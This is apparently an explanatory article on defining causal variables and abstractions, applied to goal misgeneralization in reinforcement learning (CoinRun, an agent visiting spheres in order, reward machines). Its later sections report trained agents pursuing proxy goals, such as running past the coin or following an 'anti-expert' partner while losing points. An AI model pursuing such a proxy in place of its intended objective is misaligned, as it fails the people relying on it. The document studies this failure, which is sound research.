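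Whether total cholesterol is a problematic variable also depends on the rest of the model. Casini, Moneta and Capasso, in *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, add dairy consumption to the example as a cause of LDL. Total cholesterol is unproblematic in a model that contains only dairy consumption and total cholesterol, because there it is only an effect. It becomes a problem when the model also contains something that HDL or LDL causes. Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, similarly argues that whether an action manipulates only one variable depends on which other variables the model includes. For example, a drug that lowers LDL manipulates total cholesterol in a model without LDL, but manipulates LDL in a model with separate variables for HDL and LDL.

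The second version requires two probabilities to be exactly equal. Programs that infer causal graphs from data commonly assume that such coincidences do not happen, and Spirtes and Scheines had to relax that assumption to allow for determinate effects. The equality is less surprising if some mechanism responds only to the total. For instance, a lift's overload alarm responds to the passengers' total weight, however many there are.

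### Signs of a badly chosen aggregate

The two versions of the example produce different data. In the first, among people with medium total cholesterol, 36 percent of those with Disease 1 have heart disease, compared with 77 percent of those without Disease 1. The rates differ because Disease 1 is a sign of high HDL, and HDL helps predict heart disease even when the total is known. In the second version, the rate is 30 percent in both groups. A difference like the one in the first version may mean that the total omits something relevant, but it could also have other explanations, such as a direct effect of Disease 1 on the heart.

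Casini and colleagues show how the same kind of pattern can mislead a program that searches for causal graphs. Spirtes and Scheines's model includes another illness, Disease 2, which depends on LDL alone. The two illnesses are unrelated in the population as a whole, but among people with the same total cholesterol, those without one illness are more likely to have the other. Standard programs infer from this that both illnesses cause total cholesterol, though neither does.

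Casini and colleagues conclude that one cannot detect an ill-defined variable from such statistical independencies alone. They propose looking for the separate sources of random variation in the data. In a model with the two illnesses, total cholesterol has no source of variation of its own, because anything that changes total cholesterol also changes one of the illnesses. Under their assumptions, this shows that total cholesterol is an aggregate of two hidden causes.

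### Why adjustment does not help

In a graph of the example, HDL and LDL each have arrows to both total cholesterol and heart disease. Dong attributes the association between total cholesterol and heart disease to a poor choice of variable rather than to confounding, because the arrows into total cholesterol are definitional links. A researcher might still call the two confounded and adjust for HDL or LDL, because the graph looks like that of the barometer example, in which pressure influences both the reading and the storm.

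Spirtes and Scheines's numbers show what the usual adjustment, averaging over the levels of one component, would do in the first version. Someone with low HDL and a medium total must have high LDL, and someone with high HDL must have low LDL. The two possible adjustments give:

Adjusting for HDL: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.66

Adjusting for LDL: 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.38

The first figure is the rate of heart disease that would result if doctors left everyone's HDL alone and changed LDL until the total was medium. The second is the rate if they left LDL alone and changed HDL instead. Neither is the unique effect of medium cholesterol. As Dong says, holding one component fixed turns an intervention on the aggregate into an intervention on the other component. If both are held fixed, the total cannot change. By contrast, an experimenter can move a barometer's needle while holding the air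 pressure fixed.

The remedy is to replace total cholesterol with HDL and LDL, but Dong does not always recommend the finest variables available. Coarse variables are easier to measure, cover more situations and make models simpler, so some ambiguity may be worth accepting. Researchers can also restrict the setting in which they use a coarse variable. For example, habitats with equal biodiversity may differ in stability because their species interact differently, but biodiversity may still be a well-defined cause of stability among habitats whose species interact in similar ways.

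### Rival views of well-defined interventions

Dong contrasts this account with three other positions. The statistician Paul Holland holds that only treatments can be causes, meaning things an experimenter could in principle assign to a subject, such as a drug or a diet. Attributes such as obesity cannot be causes, because nobody can change them without changing other characteristics of the subject. On this view, an instruction given to a robot could be a cause, but the robot's success presumably could not. Dong objects that this view is too strict, since scientists routinely and successfully study the effects of attributes such as mass and chemical composition.

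The epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman require a variable to satisfy consistency, meaning that different ways of setting it to the same value must lead to nearly the same outcomes. They argue that obesity fails this test because exercise and dieting could reduce it by the same amount and still have different effects on mortality. Researchers who want to inform policy may therefore do better to study exercise and diet directly.

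Pearl replies that the effect of obesity is the result of the ideal intervention do(obesity). Real programmes fall short of this ideal, and their conflicting results are not evidence about the effect of obesity itself. Dong partly agrees, because exercise can also affect mortality in ways that don't involve obesity, and researchers who know the size of that side effect may be able to subtract it. Inconsistent results are therefore not enough reason to reject a variable, since the problem may be the manipulation.

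Pearl's reply does not solve the problem for total cholesterol in the first version of the example. HDL and LDL make up the total rather than being side effects of changing it, so even an ideal intervention on the total would have to set them to particular values. Dong also thinks Pearl underestimates how often this problem arises, for instance with concepts whose meaning people dispute.

### Causal abstraction, step by step

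The theory of causal abstraction states precisely when a coarse model can stand in for a detailed one. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, set out a widely used form of it, which they take from Beckers and Halpern. Applied to cholesterol, it has three steps:

1. Assign each detailed variable to at most one coarse variable. HDL and LDL go to total cholesterol, and heart disease goes to a coarse variable of its own. The other illnesses may stay outside the coarse model.
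2. Write a map τ from detailed values to coarse ones. Here τ(low, low) = low, τ(low, high) = τ(high, low) = medium, and τ(high, high) = high. Every coarse value must correspond to at least one detailed state.
3. Compare two routes to a prediction. On one route, intervene in the detailed model and then translate the result into coarse terms. On the other, translate the intervention into coarse terms and then carry it out in the coarse model. The answers must agree for every intervention.

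If μ is a detailed intervention, M the detailed model and E the coarse one, the requirement is:

τ(M under do(μ)) = E under do(τ(μ))

In the first version of the example, setting HDL low and LDL high in the detailed model gives a heart disease probability of 0.8, while setting HDL high and LDL low gives 0.1. Both interventions translate into do(TC = medium) in the coarse model, which would have to give both 0.8 and 0.1 for that single intervention, so no coarse model of this kind exists. In the second version, both interventions give 0.3, so the coarse model can give 0.3 as well.

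Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, call the underlying requirement the abstract invariance condition. A map may merge two detailed states only if they have the same downstream effects, as far as the coarse model can represent them. The second version meets this condition if heart disease is the only effect in the coarse model. It would fail the condition if the coarse model also contained Disease 1, because the merged states give Disease 1 different probabilities, 0.9 and 0.2.

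Xia and Bareinboim's formal condition requires more than equal rates. The merged states must lead to the same coarse outcome in every individual case, with all background factors held the same. In the second version, 30 percent of people fall ill whichever way the doctor produces a medium total, but different people might fall ill under each method. Equal rates are enough to predict the results of a policy, but not to tell whether a particular patient would have stayed healthy if the doctor had used the other method.

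### When the merged states differ

Researchers often compress data without knowing whether the condition holds. Xia and Bareinboim therefore propose an alternative called a projected abstraction, which treats a coarse intervention as a random choice among the detailed interventions that fit it. Each detailed intervention is as likely to be chosen as it would be to occur naturally, given its causes.

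In their example, two insurance companies each offer two cheap plans and an expensive one. Customers have 90 percent of their claims approved under the first cheap plan and 10 percent under the second. One company sells the first plan four times as often as the second, so giving its customers "a cheap plan" leads to an approval rate of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The other company sells them in the opposite proportions, so its rate is 0.26. The coarse graph therefore needs an arrow from the company to approval, even though the company affects approval only through the choice of plan in the detailed model.

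In the first version, the same rule gives 0.61 for medium cholesterol, which is the observed rate. This prediction is correct for an intervention that reproduces the natural mix of HDL and LDL, but it does not help a patient whose drug changes only one of them. It may also become incorrect when the mix changes. This is a serious limitation for studying goals, since the usual question is what an agent will do in conditions that differ from training.

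Merging can also create confounding that the detailed model did not have. Suppose a family's unrecorded eating habits influence both its members' weight and their mix of HDL and LDL. In a coarse model, these habits influence total cholesterol, and they also influence heart disease through the part of the mix that the total omits. Xia and Bareinboim's rules therefore add an unobserved common cause of the merged variable and its effect. Dong's argument still holds when nothing influences the two components, because the association between total cholesterol and heart disease is then misleading even without a common cause.

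### Which actions count as interventions

*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) argues that even a well-specified model makes no testable predictions about actions until someone states which actions count as which interventions. In the paper's example dialogue, Sofia believes that A causes B, and predicts that setting B to 5 will leave A unchanged. Omar does something that sets B to 5, but A changes too. Sofia objects that he must have intervened on A as well. She accepts his next attempt as an intervention on B because the results match her prediction, a standard under which no experiment could prove her wrong.

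Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this circularity follows from four reasonable-sounding requirements:

- An action that has exactly the results the model predicts for an intervention counts as that intervention.
- No action counts as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts as a given intervention does not depend on which other interventions the modeller considers.
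- An action that creates dependencies that the graph rules out does not count as an intervention.

Anyone who accepts all four requirements must count an action that changes anything as an intervention if and only if its results match the model's prediction. Every model that fits the observational data then passes every experimental test. To avoid this, a researcher has to give up at least one requirement, for instance by counting any action that gives a variable the right value as an intervention on that variable alone, even if it affects other things.

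In a version of the total cholesterol example with continuous quantities, Jørgensen and colleagues let the average heart disease score equal 2 × LDL − HDL. A coarse model that fits the observational data predicts that raising total cholesterol by 1 will raise the score by 0.5. But if an experimenter raises LDL by 1, the score rises by 2. If this counts as an intervention on total cholesterol, it refutes the model, even if the experimenter doesn't know that cholesterol has two components. A defender of the model could reply that the experimenter did not change total cholesterol in the proper way, but would then have to specify the proper way in advance.

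Another of their examples is closer to an agent with a goal. A figure can move to any of six positions, with 1, 2 and 3 on the left and 4, 5 and 6 on the right. It gains a point at odd-numbered positions and loses one at even-numbered positions. If it chooses at random, it gains a point two times out of three on the left and one time out of three on the right. A coarse model with only "side" and "reward" predicts these rates correctly if "go left" means choosing at random among the three left positions. If "go left" means taking the shortest walk to the left side, the figure always ends up at position 2 and loses a point.

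Jørgensen and colleagues also see a gap in the theory of causal abstraction. The theory explains which coarse intervention corresponds to a detailed one, but not which actions count as the detailed interventions. Answering that with a still more detailed model only postpones the question. They make an exception for artificial neural networks, where researchers can set the activation of each unit directly. The same reasoning should apply to a simulated environment, whose state an experimenter can set in code, but it does not apply to a patient's blood or a household's kitchen.

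### Testing a proposed abstraction

Méloux and colleagues tested how well existing measures distinguish valid abstractions from broken ones. They assembled ten simulated systems with widely accepted coarse descriptions, including a gas of interacting particles, an early microprocessor and a small language-model-style network that ranks numbers. They also made versions in which the coarse description was wrong, and applied more than thirty measures to the original and altered versions.

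Measures that compare only observed behaviour, or the information in the two models, did not reliably detect the faults. In six further tests, each with a subtle flaw, only the researchers' own measure, the causal abstraction error, detected every flaw. It averages the disagreement between the two routes to a prediction over many interventions. It also changes detailed variables that the coarse model leaves out, to check that they have no influence. Without this check, the measure missed two of the flaws. In the cholesterol example, a model that kept LDL and omitted HDL might look sound to someone who never changed HDL.

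About 30 interventions were enough for most of the systems. Finding an error in a coarse description takes about ten times as many interventions when the description is wrong in one case in 100 as when it is wrong in one case in ten.

The results are good evidence that testing an abstraction requires interventions, but weaker evidence about how the measure would perform on a new problem, because the researchers chose the systems, the correct descriptions and the flaws. Méloux and colleagues also warn that a good score does not rule out a gerrymandered map, one complicated enough to pass the test without explaining anything. Such a map is easy to make for a goal. If someone defines success as "any state that is followed by a reward", success will predict reward perfectly, but only because the definition mentions reward.

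### What a goal would have to satisfy

Suppose the household robot succeeds if the named cup is on the table at the end of the episode. This rule gives every final state of the kitchen a definite value without mentioning any later effect, so it avoids the circular definition. But success then includes states in which the cup is intact and states in which it is cracked. A pressure sensor under the tablecloth responds the same way to both, so success has a determinate effect on the sensor, but not on whether tea leaks onto the table.

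If the robot knocks over a vase on its way to the table, the problem is different. The vase is not part of success, and an experimenter could avoid the damage by putting the cup on the table by hand. The experimenter has to decide beforehand whether this counts as setting the robot's success to "yes". Counting it is reasonable for studying how the sensor responds, but not for studying how success affects the robot's battery, since the robot never moved.

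A commanded goal usually meets the conditions more easily. A user can type "blue cup" or "the blue one, please", and these can count as the same command in a model if the robot responds to both in the same way. If the wording changes what the robot does, the command is ambiguous in the same way as a medium cholesterol level.

A learned goal is harder to treat as a coarse variable. Many different internal states of a robot could fit the description "fetches the cup nearest the sink", and they might lead to different behaviour in a new kitchen. Jørgensen and colleagues raise a similar difficulty about making a language model more honest. Developers could try to do this through human feedback or other training methods, and there is no shared understanding of whether these are the same intervention. To use "honesty" or "the learned goal" as a cause, a researcher would have to show that the different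 ways of producing it have the same effects on the behaviour in question, or specify which way they mean.

A claim of confounding also requires a second variable, the proxy. Suppose the intended goal is to have the blue cup on the table, and the proxy is to have whichever cup started beside the sink on the table. When the blue cup starts beside the sink, its final position determines both. In the form of abstraction that Méloux and colleagues use, that position cannot belong to two coarse variables. Variables that overlap can sometimes still be changed separately. For example, the sum and difference of two numbers both depend on the same two numbers, but the sum can be changed while the difference stays fixed. With the cups, however, an experimenter can separate the goal from the proxy only by starting the blue cup somewhere else, so any confounding must involve its starting place, as it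 did in the dishwasher example.

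## CoinRun: collecting the coin or reaching the end of the level

An experimenter would have to start the blue cup somewhere other than beside the sink to separate the household robot's goal from its proxy. Langosco and colleagues did something similar in 2022 with CoinRun, the video game in which a trained agent ran past the coin that earned its reward. The game is simple enough that we can list every relevant variable and ask which, if any, is the goal.

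### The experiment

Each CoinRun level is a course of platforms, pits and enemies. The agent starts on the far left and sees only the image on the screen. Touching the coin earns 10 points and ends the episode, and nothing else earns points. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues trained their agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, then tested it with the coin in a random reachable place. The agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

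They also trained agents with the coin placed at random in some training levels. Doing this in 2 percent of levels made the agents far more likely to go for the coin in the tests, and doing it in more levels increased the effect.

An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so the researchers also measured how often an agent would run through an invisible coin. The agent trained only with coins at the end missed the coin less often than this baseline, so the coin may have attracted it a little. Two replications suggest that any attraction was weak. Shah and colleagues used a different learning algorithm and ten training runs, and their agents earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) report that their trained agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of 50,000 test levels, compared with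 55.50 percent for a crude program that only moved right, sometimes jumping. They think the trained agent's skill at staying alive could explain the difference.

Langosco and colleagues also tried to determine what the agent was pursuing. They made the end wall permeable, and in all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right. The critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The agent's movements fit "go right", while the critic's estimates fit "be at the wall", so "reaching the end of the level" is only a rough name for the proxy.

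### What an experimenter can set

| Variable | What determines it | Can an experimenter set it separately? |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the coin | The program that generates the level | Yes |
| Position of the end wall | The same program | Yes |
| The agent's path | The agent's actions and the obstacles | Yes, by taking over the controls |
| Contact with the coin | The path and the coin's position | No, only by changing the path or the coin's position |
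| End of the episode | Contact, death or the time limit | Only by changing the game's code |
| Reward | Contact | Only by changing the game's code |

If the positions of the coin and the end of the level are both measured in columns from the left, they cannot be fixed independently, because a coin cannot lie in column 60 of a level with only 40 columns. Shah and colleagues avoid this by setting the coin's position as a percentage of the level's length, since any percentage can go with any length.

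The objective function, which awards 10 points for touching the coin, is not in the table because it was the same in training and testing. Langosco and colleagues intervened on the coin's position by placing the coin at random, and this had little effect on where the agent went. To intervene on the objective function, they would have had to reward the agent for something else, such as touching the wall. Goal attainment changed in the tests only because they moved the coin.

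Armstrong and colleagues write out two reward functions. One gives 1 when the agent first gets the coin, and the other gives 1 when it first reaches the right-hand end of the level. The two agree on every training level, where the coin is at the right-hand end, but can disagree when the coin is elsewhere. Both are functions of the same path, and replacing one with the other does not move any object in the level.

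A proprietary algorithm called ACE compared training images with images from 50 new levels, for which it had no reward information, and produced two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end of the level. A person could then pick the right function by comparing two pictures. An agent trained further on that function got the coin in 71.70 percent of test levels. An agent that maximized the average of the two functions, which required no human choice, got it in 65.42 percent.

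### Two meanings of "finish the level"

Finishing a level can mean reaching the far wall or triggering the event that successfully ends the episode, which in CoinRun is touching the coin. The game's documentation, *Procedurally Generated Game-Like RL Environments*, describes the goal as collecting "the coin at the far right of the level", which includes both the coin and its location.

The two meanings describe different outcomes when the coin is not at the end of the level. According to *coinrun videos*, a page of recordings from the replication by Shah and colleagues, the agent goes to the end of the level and the episode eventually times out with no reward. Armstrong and colleagues show an agent jumping against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin visible behind it.

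"Finishing the level" can mean reaching the wall or ending the episode successfully. In the first sense, the agent can finish without touching the coin, or touch the coin without finishing, and the sentence "the agent learned to finish the level instead of collecting the coin" is roughly true. In the second sense, the game's rules make finishing and touching the coin the same event, so the sentence contradicts itself and there aren't two things that could be confounded.

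### Three ways to collect a coin

Suppose an experimenter wants to carry out the intervention do(coin collected = yes). The agent is running to the right in column 25 of a level, and the coin is on a ledge behind it in column 20. The experimenter could:

- take over the controls and walk the agent back to the coin, so that the episode ends in column 20;
- move the coin into the agent's path, say to column 45, so that the episode ends there;
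- edit the game's record to register a collected coin, so that the episode ends at once in column 25.

The agent gets 10 points in each case, so the intervention has a determinate effect on the reward. But its effect on where the agent ends up is ambiguous, in the same way as the effect of medium total cholesterol on Disease 1.

Even the effect on reward is definite only if points count the same whenever they arrive. Langosco and colleagues' training algorithm multiplied each reward by 0.999 for every step of delay. A coin collected after 100 steps was therefore worth about 9.05 points at the start of the episode, and one collected after 300 steps was worth about 7.41.

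The choice of method would matter more if the agent were still learning. Moving coins into its path would reward it for running to the right, while episodes in which it walked back to the coin would give it evidence that the coin mattered. The effect of collecting more coins in training on the agent's learned goal would therefore depend on how the agent collected them.

### Was the coin confounded with the end of the level?

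The best argument for saying so is that a single program places both the coin and the wall. Suppose one training level is 40 columns long and another is 60. The agent's run ends near column 40 in the shorter level and near column 60 in the longer one, and in both cases the coin is there. Someone who had watched only training episodes might conclude that the agent was following the coin. But the length of the level is a common cause:

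coin's position ← length of level → where the agent's run ends

If the coin were moved to column 20 of the longer level, the agent would usually still head for column 60. This is literal confounding, structured like the barometer example, and it misleads an observer about what the agent responds to.

However, people who say that the coin and the end of the level were confounded are usually trying to explain what the agent learned from its rewards. The relevant association is then between reaching the end and receiving points. In the training levels, reaching the end caused the reward by bringing the agent into contact with the coin, so no common cause is needed to explain the association. Anyone who had taken over the controls and steered the agent to the end would have earned the 10 points.

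The training data contained no episodes in which the agent reached the end of the level without finding the coin there, or found the coin elsewhere. Epidemiologists treat this lack of variation as a separate problem from confounding. *Positivity* (Zivich, Cole and Westreich, 2022) discusses the requirement that every group in a population have some chance of receiving each treatment being compared. In its example, all 15 people in one group took the treatment, so the data cannot directly show how that group would have fared without it.

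Such a gap has two possible explanations. People in that group may be unable to go untreated, in which case a larger sample will not help. Or they may go untreated 1 percent of the time. A sample of 15 would then contain no untreated people about 86 percent of the time, but a larger sample would probably include some. Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 1*, notes that where the requirement fails, observations cannot support valid causal inferences even without confounding.

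CoinRun passes the test of independent fixability but fails positivity. The game allows a coin in the middle of a level, so the combination is possible, which is all that independent fixability requires. Positivity also requires that the combination could appear in the data. The training program never put a coin there, so generating more levels with it would not have helped.

An invented example shows the effect of slightly varying the coin's position. An agent that ignores the coin plays 1,000 training levels and dies in 200 of them. The coin is always at the end in one version of the training, and elsewhere in 50 levels (5 percent) in the other. In those 50 levels, the agent dies in 10, runs into the coin by accident in 20, and reaches the end without the coin in 20.

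| Reached the end | Touched the coin | Episodes, coin elsewhere in 0% | Episodes, coin elsewhere in 5% | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 800 | 760 | 10 |
| yes | no | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| no | yes | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| no | no | 200 | 200 | 0 |

When the coin is always at the end, a rule that rewards collecting the coin and a rule that rewards reaching the end both fit all 1,000 episodes. An analyst who wanted to hold contact with the coin fixed and vary whether the agent reached the end would have no episodes to compare. Adjustment can't fix this because it only reweights existing episodes. Some researchers call this problem goal-environment ambiguity.

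When the coin is somewhere other than the end of the level in 5 percent of levels, we can compare how touching the coin and reaching the end affect the reward. Once contact with the coin is fixed, reaching the end makes no difference, because the reward is always 10 with contact and always 0 without it.

The description "confounded" fits some other failures in reinforcement learning better. *Bad Habits* (Suau et al., 2023) describes *policy confounding*, in which the agent's own way of acting is the common cause. An agent that always takes the same route, for example, could learn to turn left on its twelfth step instead of at the junction. The twelfth step coincides with the junction only because the agent always takes that route, and a different route through the same environment would reveal the error. In CoinRun's training levels, the coin was at the end however the agent moved, so no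 route would have revealed such an error.

### How much variation is enough

In the 5 percent version of the example, the agent that ignores the coin earns 7,800 points. An agent that went for the coin and died just as often would earn 8,000, so learning the intended goal would raise the score by only about 2.5 percent. Training may stop before it closes such a small gap.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, make this argument precise. They define a goal as a reward function R and a proxy as another reward function R̃. What varies is the level, θ, which includes such things as the layout of a maze. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the goal. Writing V(π; θ) for the expected reward of policy π in level θ, this means:

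argmax V^R̃(π; θ) ⊆ argmax V^R(π; θ)

Suppose that a fraction α of training levels can distinguish collecting the coin from reaching the end of the level, and that the total reward on each level lies between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly loses at most 1 on each of these levels and nothing on the others, so it loses at most α on average. If training can stop at any policy within ε of the best possible score, and α is no larger than ε, it can stop at one that pursues only the proxy. The theorem shows only that this is possible, since it does not model which solutions a network tends to find.

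In one set of experiments, a simulated mouse had to reach a piece of cheese that was usually in the corner of a maze. With ordinary training, the mouse kept heading for the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in at least about 10 percent of training levels. The threshold was similar in a task with keys and chests, but only about 1 percent in a maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish. The 2 percent that was enough in CoinRun therefore does not apply to every environment.

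The kind of variation also matters. Shah and colleagues trained agents on levels with coins only at 80, 90 or 100 percent of the level's length. These agents went for coins anywhere, so they must have extrapolated to the earlier parts of the level, which never contained a coin in training. In a comparable experiment, Langosco and colleagues placed cheese in a region around the corner of a maze, and their agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

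Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested training methods that favour levels with high *regret*, the shortfall between the agent's reward and the best achievable reward. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret when the cheese is far from the corner, so the methods select such levels more often. In the corner task, all of the methods led to the intended behaviour when 1 percent of levels were distinguishing levels. The strongest version, which calculated the best achievable reward exactly, did so at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000. But in the task with keys and chests, the same method did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate that reward from experience.

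If none of the original training levels distinguished collecting the coin from reaching the end, the approach could work only if the program could edit levels to create some that did. The reward function must also be correct in these unusual levels. The methods change which levels the agent sees but not the objective function, which suits a problem caused by missing variation in the levels.

### Predicting goals from training history

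When training leaves the choice between two goals open, something else must determine which one the agent pursues. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict this from an agent's training history. Their agents moved through small mazes and earned a reward for reaching an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Of the 108 agents, 12 trained on one object each, and the other 96 trained first on one of those 12 objects and then on one of eight.

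Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They tested 276 pairs of objects for 100 episodes each, including colours and shapes that no agent had seen in training. In this study, the training goal is the rewarded object, and an agent's learned preferences are its choices between the objects in each pair.

The preferences were fairly consistent. When Brown and Young gave each object a score and used the scores to predict pairs they had held back, they correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90 percent of cases. They also found that:

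- Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, and crosses had the strongest influence.
- Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second, even for features that the second goal lacked.
- When both goals shared a feature, agents came to value it more, and they valued the new feature of the second goal less than they otherwise would have.

Training an agent only on red crosses creates the same ambiguity as in CoinRun. "Go to the red thing" and "go to the cross" earn the same reward in every training maze, so the training data don't determine which one the agent learns. That depends on the network's tendencies, which differ between set-ups. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, following colour over shape.

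To predict preferences, Brown and Young use a method called *latent policy gradients*. It represents an agent by ten numbers, w, as many as there were colours (four) and shapes (six) in the whole study. If φ lists an object's features and S is a matrix that describes how strongly training on one feature affects the value of each feature, the object's value is:

v = φ · Sw

The higher the value, the more likely the agent is to go to the object. The method simulates training by adjusting w until the rewarded object's value approaches a fixed target.

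A simplified calculation, with all features equally easy to learn and a target value of 4, shows how the order of training can matter. Training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" a value of 2 each. If the agent then trains on a black cross, "cross" already contributes 2, and the remaining 2 are split equally, raising "cross" to 3 and "black" to 1. The agent now prefers a red ring to a black ring, even though it trained on a black object last. Reversing the two stages would reverse the preference, because "black" would have a value of 2 and "red" a value of 1.

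Brown and Young fitted one set of 57 parameters to 298 agents, including some trained with an extra, unrewarded object in the maze. A version fitted only to agents trained in one stage also predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. But a variant that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explained only a small part of the differences. The study used only one type of network. It also trained each agent only once, so some apparent effects of a particular training history may be due to chance.

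The goal here is an objective function, so it is a variable only in a model where each case is a whole training history. The method does not need a node for the goal in the smaller model of the maze. In the larger model, the goal passes the test of independent fixability, because Brown and Young could pair any of the 12 first-stage goals with any of the eight second-stage goals. They trained an agent on every combination, so the two goals were not confounded.

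The ten numbers in w are a candidate for the learned goal, but Brown and Young inferred them from the agent's behaviour and did not find them in the network. To show that the numbers describe an internal cause of the agent's choices, someone would have to find the corresponding state in the network, change it, and check that the choices changed as predicted.

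## Visiting spheres in order: a goal that depends on the whole episode

The goal in CoinRun concerns a single event, touching the coin, but other goals concern several events and their order. In one well-known case of goal misgeneralization, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order.

### An agent that followed its partner

Shah and colleagues reported the case in 2022. They designed most of their examples but found this one in an agent that a team at Google DeepMind had trained to learn by watching others. *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023) describes the agent and its world, a simulated landscape with bumpy ground, obstacles and coloured spheres. At the start of each episode, the game picks a random circular order of the spheres, which is hidden from the agent. Both directions around the circle count as correct.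 The agent gains a point for the first sphere it enters and for each later one that follows the correct order, and loses a point for entering a wrong one. Five spheres have 24 circular orders, two of which are correct, so a random guess has a 1 in 12 chance of being right.

During training, the agent often had a partner to watch. According to *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), an earlier paper on the same agent, the partner was a simple program that received the correct order from the game. The partner visited the spheres in that order and vanished from view at random moments, so the agent had to remember what it had seen. The agent earned no points for following its partner, but a separate training exercise made it predict where the partner was.

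The agent learned to follow its partner. Bhoopchand and colleagues tested this by having the partner go around the circle in either of the two correct directions. In 1,000 trials, every circuit the agent completed went in the direction its partner had shown. Both directions earned the same reward, so this is strong evidence that the partner's route caused the agent's.

Shah and colleagues then replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent kept following it, crossing the landscape skilfully but losing more and more points. It scored far worse than a policy of moving at random, which, like doing nothing, would usually have earned 0 or 1 points. The agent's inputs included its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to detect the problem. Bhoopchand and colleagues found that the agent would even repeat a wrong route after the partner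 had left.

They attribute this to training the agent only with near-perfect partners, and suggest adding unreliable ones. Agents of this kind can learn to do the task without a partner. In a simpler version with flat ground and four spheres, an agent learned first to follow, then to remember the route, and finally to find the order by trial and error. When the training program enlarged the world as the agent improved, the agent never reached the last stage.

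### Why one state is not enough

A snapshot of the agent inside the yellow sphere does not show whether it has visited the spheres in the right order, because order is a property of the trajectory. Two episodes can pass through the same position, one after a correct sequence and the other after a wrong one.

This matters because most reinforcement learning uses *Markov* rewards, which depend only on the present state and action (and, in some versions, the next state). Past events affect such a reward only if they have left a trace in the present state. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked which tasks rewards of this kind can express. They imagine a designer who has a task in mind and must convey it to a learning agent through rewards alone. The task can take three forms:

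- **A set of acceptable policies.** The reward must make every acceptable policy optimal and every other policy worse.
- **An ordering of policies.** The designer ranks some policies above others and may leave some pairs unranked. The expected total reward must agree with the ranking.
- **An ordering of trajectories.** The designer ranks sequences of states and actions of a fixed length, and the total reward of each sequence must agree with the ranking.

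Abel and colleagues prove that each form includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. Their main counterexample has two states and two actions, and the task is to take each action in exactly one state. For example, an agent walks through room 1 and then room 2. Each room has a red button and a green button, and the agent must press one of each colour, in either order.

Let R(1, red) be the reward for pressing red in room 1, and so on, and let γ be the discount applied to the second reward. The four possible trajectories earn:

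red, green: R(1, red) + γR(2, green)

green, red: R(1, green) + γR(2, red)

red, red: R(1, red) + γR(2, red)

green, green: R(1, green) + γR(2, green)

The first two trajectories are good and the last two are bad. Each pair's total reward is the sum of the same four terms, so the two totals are equal. No choice of rewards or discount can make each good trajectory earn more than each bad one, because the good pair's total would then be larger. The reward for the second button would have to depend on the first, but nothing about room 2 shows which button the agent pressed in room 1.

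The result depends on a strict definition of expressing a task. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that if a task is just a single policy with one fixed action for each state, some Markov reward always makes that policy optimal. A designer could give one point for red in room 1 and one for green in room 2, and the agent would learn to press red, then green. But "green, red", which is equally good, would get no points, fewer than either bad trajectory.

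A similar argument applies to the spheres. Suppose there are three, A, B and C, and the agent starts each visit from the same central spot and returns there afterwards. The designer wants the sequence A, B, C to earn more than any other sequence of three visits. The state is the same before every visit, so a Markov reward can only give fixed amounts a, b and c for visiting the three spheres. Without discounting, A, B, C earns the same as B, A, C. With discounting, earlier rewards count for more, so A, B, C beats B, A, C only if a is greater than b, and it beats C, B, A only if a is greater than c. But then visiting A three times earns more than A, B, C.

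### A variable that records progress

The standard repair is to add a memory variable to the state. One bit is enough for the two rooms: it records the first button, and the reward for the second depends on whether the colours differ. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, give a general method. A *reward machine* has a finite set of memory states, one of which is the starting state. As the agent acts, a labelling function picks out relevant events, such as "the agent has reached the coffee". One rule uses the current memory state and the event to determine the next memory state, and another determines the reward:

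next memory state = δ_u(memory state, event)

reward = δ_r(memory state, event)

In their example, an agent has to deliver coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in a state where reaching the office earns nothing. Reaching the coffee moves the machine to a second state, where reaching the office earns one point. Stepping on a decoration ends the task without a reward.

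A machine for visiting A, B and C in that order, with no second chances, needs three working states and two final ones, "done" and "failed":

| Memory state | Agent enters A | Agent enters B | Agent enters C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no spheres yet | go to 1 | failed | failed |
| 1: A | failed | go to 2 | failed |
| 2: A, then B | failed | failed | done, 1 point |

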